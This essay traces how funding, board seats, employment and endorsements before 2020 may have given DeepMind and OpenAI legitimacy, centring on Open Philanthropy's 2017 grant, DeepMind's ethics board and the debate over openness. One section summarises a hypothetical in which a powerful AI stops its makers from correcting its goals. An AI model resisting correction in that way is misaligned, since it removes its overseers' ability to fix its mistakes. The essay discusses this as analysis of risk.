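# Safety endorsement as a source of legitimacy for AGI labs: the arguments before 2020

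## What the worry was and whom it concerned

In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project awarded $30 million to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory trying to advance artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, counted advanced AI among the possible causes of a global catastrophe. The next month Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, and that the laboratory's real gain was the funder's good name.

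Throughout the 2010s, people who feared that advanced AI could end in disaster funded, advised, joined and publicly supported the companies trying to build it. Critics, some from the same circle, objected that these ties made the companies look responsible, softened criticism of them and drew in idealistic staff. Defenders replied that people close to a laboratory could make it more careful, and that its prestige could help the study of AI risk, which many scientists still thought absurd.

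### The labs and the AI-risk community

The companies were AGI labs, organisations whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do practically any cognitive task a human can. Before 2020 these were chiefly DeepMind and OpenAI. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy named those two as groups it wanted to be close to, along with a doubtful third, Vicarious, which published too little about its work for an outsider to judge.

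Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Their mission, according to TIME, was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg took the dangers seriously. He went on to lead the company's technical safety team, and he used to raise the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. So DeepMind didn't need outsiders to raise the worry, and any reputation it had for care may have come partly from within the company.

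OpenAI began in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) hoped to become a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". It promised to publish its research and wanted many people to have access to AI. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, includes a copy of the statement with the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely"; the version on OpenAI's own website lacks the word "safely". OpenAI also wanted to attract staff, and its founders hoped that their goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field".

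The other side was the AI-risk community, the researchers, funders and writers who thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces its institutions back to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) followed in 2005 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Open Philanthropy made the subject a focus area in 2016. Broadly, the community wanted alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to get ahead of capabilities research, which makes the systems able to do more. (Some texts of 2017 call the latter "capacity" research.) The two camps were not entirely separate. MIRI's first mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, an aim it dropped only in 2007.

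### What an outsider could read into a tie

An endorsement is any public tie to a lab that an observer could read as approval, so a person can endorse a lab without meaning to. Different ties also justify different conclusions.

Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, whom Timelines Wiki lists as key funders of the early AI-risk organisations, both invested in DeepMind. An outsider could conclude that two men who knew the arguments about catastrophe did not think this company especially likely to cause one. But people also invest for profit, or to get the company to listen to them, and the purchase of shares doesn't reveal the motive. A grant seems to be stronger evidence of approval, because the donor expects no return and presumably gives because the work is good. That inference can also be wrong, since Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI,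 and only secondarily from the work that its money would pay for.

A board seat suggests supervision. A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI published a list of its directors that included Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. A reader could reasonably suppose that someone worried about AI risk was watching from inside and would object if things went badly, though the list didn't show how much influence he had. Having an expert as an adviser suggests something weaker, that the expert has seen the plans and is willing to be associated with them. Advice also went from the lab to its funder, since two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. An outsider could take this as a sign that the funder knew the lab well, or as a reason to doubt that its judgement was independent.

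Joint letters are the weakest tie. Lab founders and AI-risk researchers both signed the Open Letter on Artificial Intelligence of 2015 and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, but their signatures show little more than agreement on a text. Employment is much more persuasive, because when a researcher known for caution takes a job at a lab, others may suppose that he has seen the place close up and found it acceptable. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another of Hoffman's posts, calls Christiano one of the most careful thinkers on the subject that Hoffman knew, and notes with some puzzlement that he worked at OpenAI. Such employment became normal in the field. In an essay read on the SSC Podcast, Scott Alexander later observed that two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside the two biggest capabilities companies, and asked his audience to imagine Greenpeace and Exxon going to the same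 parties as members of one "fossil fuel community".

### Three alleged effects and a separate complaint

A lab would gain legitimacy from all this, meaning that outsiders would believe it is entitled to do what it does and can be trusted to do it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) defines the term similarly, as "the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system". It distinguishes legitimacy from reputation, which concerns how much people like an organisation, and from status, which concerns honour and membership of a group. Someone can dislike a company and still think it has every right to carry on. The review also cites an older point by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, that legitimacy "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned".

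Reputational cover is undeserved protection from criticism, which a lab gains from a tie and not from its own conduct. Many people would now call this "safety-washing", but that term dates from Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022). Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, use it differently, for progress in capabilities that researchers present as progress in safety. The term also tends to imply a scheme on the lab's part, whereas a lab can acquire reputational cover from a well-meaning friend without any scheme.

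The critics worried about three effects, which they often didn't distinguish. The first was that safety endorsement would give a lab a responsible public image. Hoffman described what OpenAI received as "buy-in for OpenAI as an AI safety and capacity venture", which would let an organisation doing mostly capabilities research pass for a safety project.

The second is weaker criticism. A funder that attacks its own grantee casts doubt on its own judgement, and an employee who attacks his employer risks his job. Hoffman expected that if the field's main funder supported OpenAI and the other organisations it funded said nothing against OpenAI, newcomers would mistake this for a consensus. He also gave some reason to think that the silence hid disagreement. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he reported talking to many people in the AI-risk community without finding one who would defend the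 original conception of OpenAI as his own opinion. That is one critic's account of private conversations, and it cannot show that the ties caused the silence. A recollection in *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* comes slightly closer to showing how support for OpenAI could weaken criticism. Its writer thought OpenAI was clearly bad and took the news of the 2017 grant for an April Fools' joke, but then quickly accepted that a board seat might be worth a lot. It is unclear whether the grant gave OpenAI cover in this case, since the writer may simply have been persuaded by a good argument.

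The third effect is easier recruitment of idealistic staff. People who become convinced that AI could be catastrophic, and want a career preventing it, have to decide where to apply. Hoffman feared that an organisation devoted to short-run capabilities would "dominate AI safety's public image", so that such people would have trouble finding groups like MIRI and FHI that worked on the long-run problem. A lab might attract the few researchers it most wanted even if the general public took no interest in it.

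All three differ from the complaint that the labs sped up a race, although the same people often made both. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* presents the racing argument clearly. It argues that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead, which gave it time to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. OpenAI shortened that time by becoming a credible competitor, and its habit of publishing results helped others who might care less about safety to catch up. This argument doesn't depend on endorsement, because the race would have been just as real if everyone in the AI-risk community had shunned OpenAI from the first day.

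The charge about legitimacy could also hold if OpenAI did not speed up AI. Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If so, there was no dangerous race, but OpenAI could still draw attention, money and recruits away from alignment research by looking like the place where it happened. Showing whether or not OpenAI sped up AI therefore does not settle the charge about legitimacy.

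### Four conditions

For the worry about legitimacy to be right in a given case, four things must be true together:

1. Outsiders notice the tie.
2. They trust the lab more because of it.
3. The lab's conduct does not merit that trust.
4. The lab would not have had the trust anyway.

The first condition is the easiest to satisfy, at least for some outsiders. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, and OpenAI published the names of its board members. But few people outside philanthropy and AI research had any reason to know what Open Philanthropy was.

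A commenter under Hoffman's post immediately objected to the second, saying they could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was not worried about people who had already thought about the subject. Neither of them had data, but Hoffman predicted that somebody deciding where to give money a year later would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and "interpret that as an endorsement".

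Research on other industries makes the prediction plausible. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* describes a study in which Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels followed 301 young biotechnology firms and measured how soon each went public and at what valuation. Firms with prominent partners did better than comparable firms without them, and the advantage was largest where outsiders had little else to judge them by. For Invitron, which went public before it was three years old, the results implied that a partnership with Monsanto raised its market value by 91 per cent. For Cytogen, which was six, the implied gain from a stake held by the similarly respected American Cyanamid was less than 1 per cent. OpenAI was about fifteen months old when it received the grant, young enough that a well-regarded partner ought to count. The parallel is limited because investors pricing shares are not donors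 or recruits judging whether a lab is dangerous, and because a partner like Monsanto also brings skills and money, which the researchers think worked together with the reputational gain.

The third condition separates endorsements that provide cover from those that provide information. If a lab really is careful, a knowledgeable friend who vouches for it helps everyone. In 2017 OpenAI had little record to judge, and the two sides relied on different evidence. Open Philanthropy, after visiting the office and talking with OpenAI's leaders and other organisations, judged the leadership "highly value-aligned with us". Hoffman thought that OpenAI's mission itself increased the risk, so its leaders' good intentions would not help. Deephouse and colleagues call an organisation "proper" when someone has deliberately examined it and "accepted" when people merely take it for granted, and they note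 that acceptance often follows an influential party's approval. Open Philanthropy had examined OpenAI, but those who relied on Open Philanthropy had not, and they would be slow to notice if the lab changed.

The defence rests mainly on the fourth condition. OpenAI had flattering press coverage before it received any grant. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) appeared the day after the launch and introduced the project through its famous backers and its "wunderkind" research director, Ilya Sutskever. A commenter under Hoffman's post asked for evidence that a lab with full funding, famous founders and all the talent it wanted needed anyone to legitimise it. An insider's account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* supports the commenter's doubt, describing Altman's attitude to the proposed partnership as "we'd love to have you. no worries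 if not."

These replies are strong against the claim that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy in order to exist or to impress journalists. They are weaker against Hoffman's worry, which concerned people looking for ways to reduce AI risk. Musk's fame and a billion dollars would not by themselves persuade these people that a new AGI lab was good, and some of them saw a rich new lab as the problem. The approval of the community's largest funder might well persuade them. The fourth condition therefore has to be assessed separately for each audience, and the launch publicity does not settle whether it holds for people trying to reduce AI risk.

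### Legitimacy in the other direction

AI safety, like the labs, lacked legitimacy. According to Timelines Wiki, it was closely connected with transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, until about 2012, and only then moved towards the mainstream. Legg told TIME that many people found talk of AGI and its risks "completely bonkers". As late as 2017, a commenter under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* claimed that most machine-learning researchers saw people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Another commenter, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed and said his colleagues had debated the problem over lunch and thought it real but remote. Both relied on anecdotes, but even the second account describes a subject that few researchers would have chosen for a career.

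If researchers at a respected lab work on safety, publish the results and keep their standing among their peers, a young scientist can take up the subject without looking like a crank. Open Philanthropy hoped, among other things, that close involvement with a leading lab would bring more "legitimacy for safety-focused work" and better career options for people who wanted to do it. Deephouse and colleagues describe a related process, "legitimacy spillover", in which people judge an unfamiliar organisation by their feelings about the organisations affiliated with it.

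Which side lends legitimacy to the other depends on the audience. Among machine-learning researchers, OpenAI had the prestige and the AI-risk community needed it. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* suggested that OpenAI would have lost status by accepting a grant of the size that Open Philanthropy gave to its other safety grantees, "as though they were just another supplicant". Among donors and would-be safety researchers, the positions were closer to the reverse. Hoffman allowed for both when he called the deal "mutual validation", though he framed it as a purchase in his title. The sociologist Richard Scott, whom Deephouse and colleagues quote, denied that legitimacy is "a commodity to be possessed or exchanged", and he seems to be right on this point. A lab can make safety research respectable among scientists while the safety community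 makes the lab respectable among idealists, and neither loses legitimacy by doing so. Evidence that the field gained respect from its ties to the labs is therefore not evidence against the labs having gained cover.

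## 2010 to 2016: how DeepMind and OpenAI came to be tied to the AI-risk community

The ties began with investments. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, at first doubted that AI was dangerous. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he changed his mind in March 2009, after Eliezer Yudkowsky talked to him for four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant. DeepMind started the next year, and Tallinn became an early backer and board member. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. A start-up will take money from somebody, so an investor who worries about AI risk can buy shares that would otherwise go to one who doesn't.

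Jaan Tallinn's investment in DeepMind cannot have displaced much money from other investors. In the discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended with about 1 per cent of the company. If his involvement made DeepMind more careful, it was probably through his board seat. Outsiders could easily miss that he had bought the shares as a precaution. Years later the host of the podcast Manifold introduced him as possibly "the world's greatest AI investor", which described his success as an investor but not this motive.

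Elon Musk gave a similar reason for investing in DeepMind. Fortune (2017) reported that he invested out of fear of what AI might do, not for profit. In June 2014 he had told CNBC that he put money into DeepMind and Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", but when the interviewers asked what he could do about the dangers, he said he didn't know.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with the AI-risk community, discussed the interview in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. One objected that DeepMind did ordinary AI research and no safety engineering, so Musk was funding unsafe AI: "Good intentions don't leak value into the consequences of your acts." Another guessed that companies might tell their investors things they would tell nobody else. Others were pleased that a famous man had taken up the subject and might go on to support MIRI. Nobody in the thread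 worried that Musk's name would make DeepMind look safe.

Musk was watching DeepMind but had no control over who owned it. *The control key* (2023) recounts his argument with Larry Page of Google, who thought that if machines someday surpassed people, that would simply be the next stage of evolution, and who called Musk a "specist" for favouring his own species. At the end of 2013, Musk was dismayed to hear that Page planned to buy DeepMind.

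### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Neither company mentioned an ethics board at the time, and the public learned of it only through a leak to The Information, according to a Guardian article published three years later, *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Shead (2016) reported in Business Insider that DeepMind's founders had refused to sell unless Google promised to look into the ethics of what it was buying. Tallinn told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, other bidders had offered more money and that DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a "neutral ethics and safety board".

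Tallinn had been on DeepMind's side in the negotiations, and he admitted that he didn't know their details. But if he was right, the founders gave up money to get the board. That is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they could have said, though it isn't evidence of what Google intended to do.

The AI-risk community quickly approved of Google's ethics board. In a notice, the Future of Humanity Institute called the board a positive step and reported that Stuart Armstrong, one of its researchers, had "lauded" Google's decision. He did so before any outsider knew who would sit on the board or what powers it would have. Popular Science was less impressed, and ran *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* under the line "So we're good! Nothing to worry about here. Move along." A blogger, in *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), had no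 doubt that the board was good public relations for Google, but also expected it to be a useful check on the engineers if it had some influence when ethics and profits conflicted.

Two professional ethicists, Lin and Selinger (2014), raised the most careful doubts in a Forbes article, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*. They asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. In the full article, which Low (2014) reprinted on his blog, they warned that corporate ethics usually means legal compliance. They said most chief ethics officers are lawyers, who have reason not to look for harms that no law forbids, because knowing about a harm makes it harder to deny later. Since hardly any law governed AI research, they took DeepMind's demand for a board as a sign that it wanted more than protection from lawsuits.

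They also compared internal boards with external ones. An internal board can see confidential plans and the leadership listens to it, whereas outsiders can criticise without fear for their jobs. They then considered whether the board might be a smokescreen. News reports described DeepMind as "insisting" on the board, which implied that Google was reluctant, and a reluctant buyer might have agreed because the board would make "nice window-dressing". They did not claim that this had happened, and thought the answer depended on whether the board would have real opportunities to give advice. In their experience, even defence organisations that consulted ethicists cared about the answers, and they ended by calling themselves natural sceptics who were "encouraged by the news".

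Outsiders never got the information they needed to judge that. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* described Hassabis, the head of the lab, as assembling the board that would oversee it. When The Guardian asked him about the board at a press conference in January 2016, he said that it had convened and was "progressing very well", that its discussions were confidential, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its own members. That spring, according to *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said that the members were philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, that DeepMind would probably disclose their names "shortly", and that its engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments. By January 2017, DeepMind had still not named any members, said what the board discussed or confirmed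 that it had officially met.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a very capable AI could destroy humanity, defended the silence. He told The Guardian that a board with long-term concerns should above all do its job well, even if that took time, and that he could not think of another small company that had made its buyer accept such a mechanism. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the board was slow, but not to the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders couldn't tell a slow board from an idle one. DeepMind was more open about a separate panel it set up in 2016 for its work with hospitals. It published the members' names and left them unpaid and free to speak in public. Some long-term plans may have needed more confidentiality than hospital software, but that would hardly explain why the names of the other board's members were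 secret.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the newest history of DeepMind, describes a meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to which Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. A *Book review* on LessWrong, which quotes the passage, identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's words, "used what they had heard to double-cross him" by helping to start OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to manage the danger of AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, like a Manhattan Project, and the creation of a second lab ended that hope.

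Mallaby tells this from Hassabis's point of view, and the reviewer wonders how much of Musk's quarrel was really with Google and Page. Even so, the story fits neither of the expectations of 2014. If the account is right, the board had the access to DeepMind's plans that Lin and Selinger wanted for it, but that access went to people who became competitors.

Of all the ties formed in these years, DeepMind's ethics board comes closest to reputational cover. Senior people at DeepMind publicly cited it as one way the company was trying to "lead the way" on ethics, but they withheld everything that might have shown whether it deserved the credit. The board did little to satisfy journalists, who kept asking about it. It was better received by specialists, who might have been expected to be harder to please. By 2017, when DeepMind opened a separate, public ethics unit, Armstrong and Bostrom had both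 praised the board, though they could have known very little about it unless they had private information.

Personal contact may have softened criticism more than the board did. According to *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis noted "with satisfaction" that after he and Stephen Hawking met, Hawking had stopped warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Hassabis had given Musk a similar talk. The claim about Hawking is Hassabis's own, and Hawking may have heard a good argument, but the remark shows that Hassabis regarded a critic's silence as a success.

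### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought AI researchers together with people who feared AI at a conference in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter with a list of research priorities. DeepMind's three founders and the founders of Vicarious signed the letter, as did Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI.

The signatories agreed that research on making AI reliable and beneficial was important and that useful work could begin right away. They did not promise to do any of it themselves, and signing did not require a lab to limit what it built, spend money on safety or allow inspections.

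The signatures did show that serious AI scientists were willing to be publicly associated with the subject, which was notable in 2015. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent researchers found his views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Among such skeptics, the support of DeepMind's founders probably gave the AI-risk community more credibility than DeepMind gained in return. Musk then gave $10 million for research. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that Etzioni himself attended the Future of Life Institute's later meeting at Asilomar, along with Hassabis, Bostrom and Musk.

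### OpenAI's launch

By the end of 2015 Musk was one of the AI-risk community's best-known supporters. Besides making his gift, he had joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes his guess that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and his remark that "we're summoning the demon". So when he and Sam Altman announced OpenAI that December, with Musk as a co-chair, the lab already had the endorsement of someone who feared AI.

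The announcement said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. But it described no research programme on controlling such a system, and OpenAI relied instead on non-profit status, publication and wide access.

Musk and Altman explained the idea in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Both saw the main danger as the wrong person controlling AI. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that it would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs used by many people would restrain the occasional villain better than a single all-powerful AI could. Musk said that they had debated the question "quite a bit".

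### Alexander's argument from a fast takeoff

The blogger Scott Alexander thought OpenAI's founders had overlooked the possibility that nobody would control a powerful AI. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander 2015) imagines a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, rather than a Dr. Evil who misuses AI. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of hand, so he will test his for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because testing takes years, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and the best hope is that the cleverest researchers join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. If Dr. Good then publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI without testing it. Alexander concluded that an open policy lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

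How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made good sense if AI improved gradually, because many people would then have systems of similar strength and could correct them along the way. But he took seriously the possibility of a sudden leap in ability, which Bostrom and others called a "hard takeoff". In his example, an AI is about as intelligent as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

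Alexander's argument for expecting one was that evolution took some twenty million years to get from animals like cows to early humans with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If cows are at 90 and modern humans at 100 on a scale of evolutionary effort, *Homo erectus* would score 99.9, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice lie in a tiny interval at the top. He thought that what keeps people from being even smarter is mostly crude physical limits, such as the size of head that can pass through a birth canal, which computers don't have. He concluded that once programmers discover the few basic principles needed for a cow's intelligence, they might reach human intelligence, and then surpass it, by simulating more neurons.

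The next step in the argument is that computers do what people tell them to do, which is often not what people meant. Google Maps still sometimes suggested routes over a cliff after Google's engineers had spent years perfecting it. When that happens the company corrects the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might prevent the correction. Its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand, by testing it patiently while it was still weak. A hard takeoff leaves little time for this, and tests on a weak system may not predict how a strong one will behave. If Dr. Good has published the program, he has no time at all, because somebody else will run it while he is testing.

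Finally, Alexander asked what OpenAI's founders were trying to prevent. If AI advanced slowly and one company dominated it, he argued, governments could break up the company, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. A private owner could overpower a government only if its AI grew too strong before anyone noticed. In such a hard takeoff, handing out copies would no longer help. If the owner could control an AI that strong, Dr. Evil could control one too, and OpenAI should not be giving him its research. Openness therefore protected people only if AI advanced slowly, which was the case Alexander thought least dangerous.

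The evolutionary part of this argument is the weakest. In the tens of thousands of years between spears and nuclear weapons, people's brains changed little while their shared knowledge grew enormously, so the speed of that advance is weak evidence of what a slightly better brain can do. The argument about publication is stronger because it assumes only that safety work takes time and that somebody in the race is unwilling to take that time.

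### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom reached a similar worry without relying on a sudden leap. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared in *Global Policy* in 2017, but he wrote it when OpenAI was "recently announced". He separated the problem of making AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good, and found that openness affected the two problems differently.

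If every lab has the same algorithms, labs can differ only in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. Suppose a lab needs six more months to install and test controls on an otherwise complete system. A lab with a two-year lead could take that time and still finish first, but one with rivals a few weeks behind would be overtaken. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without controls. A large lead would also matter if safety made a system less effective. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a lab far ahead of its rivals could accept that and keep its lead.

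On the political side, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits. He doubted Altman's other hope, that many AIs would keep each other in check. He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did little to protect other human-like species. AIs built from the same published code might also share the same flaw.

He also listed advantages of openness. Outside researchers might notice dangers that a lab had convinced itself to overlook, and developers who expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to cut corners. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance, but was wary of it for source code and scientific results. Results published decades before advanced AI arrived would have spread anyway, so a lab could publish freely at first and close later. But a lab that keeps that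 option has not credibly promised to share anything, and OpenAI's main argument for itself was its promise to share.

Bostrom also explains what a lab gains from being open. AI researchers like to publish because it shows their skill to colleagues and future employers, and he thought this motive was probably strongest in the most capable young ones. A lab that wants to hire them therefore has a reason, "quite independent of any altruistic concern", to let them publish. OpenAI's founders also gave recruitment as a reason for openness in their private emails. Openness also lets a lab compare its work with outside standards and show off its achievements "for prestige and glory". Bostrom remarked that OpenAI had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity".

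Bostrom did not make an argument about legitimacy, though these points could have supported one. Outsiders might take OpenAI's openness for generosity, even though a lab that cared only about hiring would have chosen much the same policy in its early years. He mentioned the brand only to illustrate how open the field already was, and he set the private benefits aside because his subject was whether openness was good for the world.

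### Worried people on the inside

Both critics objected to OpenAI's plan, not to the AI-risk community's involvement. Alexander found the involvement reassuring. He noted that the project included Musk, Altman, Thiel and others who had read Bostrom and were "deeply concerned about AI risk". His biggest hope was that they knew something he didn't, and he declined to question the decisions of people "smarter and better informed than I am". This may be the earliest case of an endorsement softening criticism of OpenAI, and it happened within days of the launch. But it softened only the end of his critique, after he had compared OpenAI's plan to sending instructions for an unstable atomic bomb to every household in the world.

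The community's institutions did not suppress the criticism either. The Future of Life Institute republished the essay on 17 December, less than a week after it had posted OpenAI's launch statement. Bostrom's case is a little different, because he thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, as well as Paul Christiano, for comments on his paper. Academics routinely show drafts to the people they write about, and the paper is critical of OpenAI's founding idea. But the acknowledgements show that the criticism took place within a small circle.

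Bostrom recommended closer ties between rival developers in general. He said that holding stock in each other, doing joint research, pledging to collaborate and endorsing shared principles could make them less inclined to sacrifice safety for speed. On this view, the 2015 open letter could be useful even though it bound nobody, since people who have met and agreed on something may find it easier to cooperate later. Mallaby's account of the SpaceX meeting is a counterexample, because that meeting was supposed to build trust and apparently destroyed it.

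The usual defence in these years was that a lab with worried people inside is better than a lab without them. Tallinn made a version of this argument in his remark about displacing careless money. He also defended the ethics board as "a partial solution", because leaving powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to turn out well. Alexander's defence of OpenAI was gloomier. People in the field had given him the impression that several Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought OpenAI might be "an act of desperation", in which Dr. Good took a large risk to get ahead so that at least some safety research could happen.

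It is reasonable to defend worried investors' involvement in DeepMind. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman did not need Tallinn's 1 per cent to found the company, and Google and, reportedly, Facebook both wanted to buy it. If every worried investor had stayed away, DeepMind would very likely have gone ahead with fewer people asking about catastrophe, and perhaps with no ethics board. But the defence also requires evidence that the worried people changed something. Musk could not prevent the sale, and there is no public record of the ethics board altering a decision.

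OpenAI is harder to defend in this way because worried people started it instead of joining an existing lab. The alternative in 2015 was probably no OpenAI rather than a careless one, with DeepMind further ahead and owned by Google. Whether that would have been worse depends on how one judges Google. Musk had grounds for alarm, since he had heard Page dismiss the survival of the human species as a sentimental concern. Someone who trusted Hassabis to slow down when it mattered would have preferred that DeepMind keep its lead. In 2026 an interviewer for Persuasion suggested to Mallaby that people who fear the technology keep leading the effort to build it, at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and he agreed.

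Tallinn treated the two labs differently. Semafor reported that he offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there, but in the end put no money into it.

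## March 2017: Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its stated reasons

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy published its reasons mainly because of the grant's size and unusual structure. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote the summary, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. The staff may only have corrected facts, but outsiders who wanted an independent opinion of the lab got one that the lab had already seen.

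OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied by proposing to support the whole organisation and take part in governing it. By its own description, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. A programme meant to reduce the risks of AI would therefore be paying largely for capabilities research, and Open Philanthropy had to explain why that made sense.

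### Why the funder wanted to be close to a lab

The explanation starts from "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of its AI programme, put the chance of such AI by 2036 at more than 10 per cent. If it arrived that soon, only a few organisations were likely to be involved. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best matched what it was looking for: groups outside universities and government that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers.

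Open Philanthropy expected such labs to give safety researchers somewhere to work, which would matter especially if industry became more important than universities. The labs would also help shape policy discussion if transformative AI seemed near, and they could make work on AI risk more respectable. A funder close to one of them could encourage all this from inside, while learning about the field and meeting its best researchers. Open Philanthropy therefore wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and Good Ventures, the foundation it advised, repeated the statement on its own website.

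Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for close study of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI.

In June 2017, Karnofsky defended the grant at an event in San Francisco, calling it a "big risky swing". GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator he had co-founded, published the transcript. He said his team knew how to help build an academic field but had no idea how to influence industry, which had the best jobs and the most prestige. The team could not make a grant to Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, he said, but it could make one to OpenAI, which was a non-profit. He described the purpose as more to have a say in what OpenAI became than to speed up OpenAI in its existing form.

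An audience member had heard worries that OpenAI might directly contribute to a bad outcome. Karnofsky rejected the idea that safety research and capabilities research are in a race, though he did not claim to have "zero concerns". He thought safety research would become easier as powerful AI came closer, and doubted the value of doing ten years of it before making any progress in capabilities. Dewey likewise said some safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on. He also thought Open Philanthropy had no good way to slow AI down, because the rest of society was putting so much money and pressure behind it.

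If Dewey was right about the money, the $30 million probably had little effect on how fast AI developed, but the worry that the grant gave OpenAI legitimacy never depended on the money having such an effect.

Karnofsky also told the audience that his team had gone through the arguments for and against the grant with FHI and MIRI, but he did not report what they had advised. Both organisations received money from Open Philanthropy. In an interview the following February, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Karnofsky made the general point that people are often afraid to criticise a philanthropist, so he might do the wrong thing and never find out. The consultation was still worthwhile, but the lack of public objection from FHI or MIRI is weak evidence that they approved.

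### Legitimacy for safety work

Open Philanthropy's wider strategy was to build a research field. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely if experts had already spent years studying transformative AI and criticising each other's work than if it arrived as a surprise. Since nobody can rerun history to see which projects helped, he proposed tracking the field's growth and quality instead. Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and it planned a fellowship for doctoral students.

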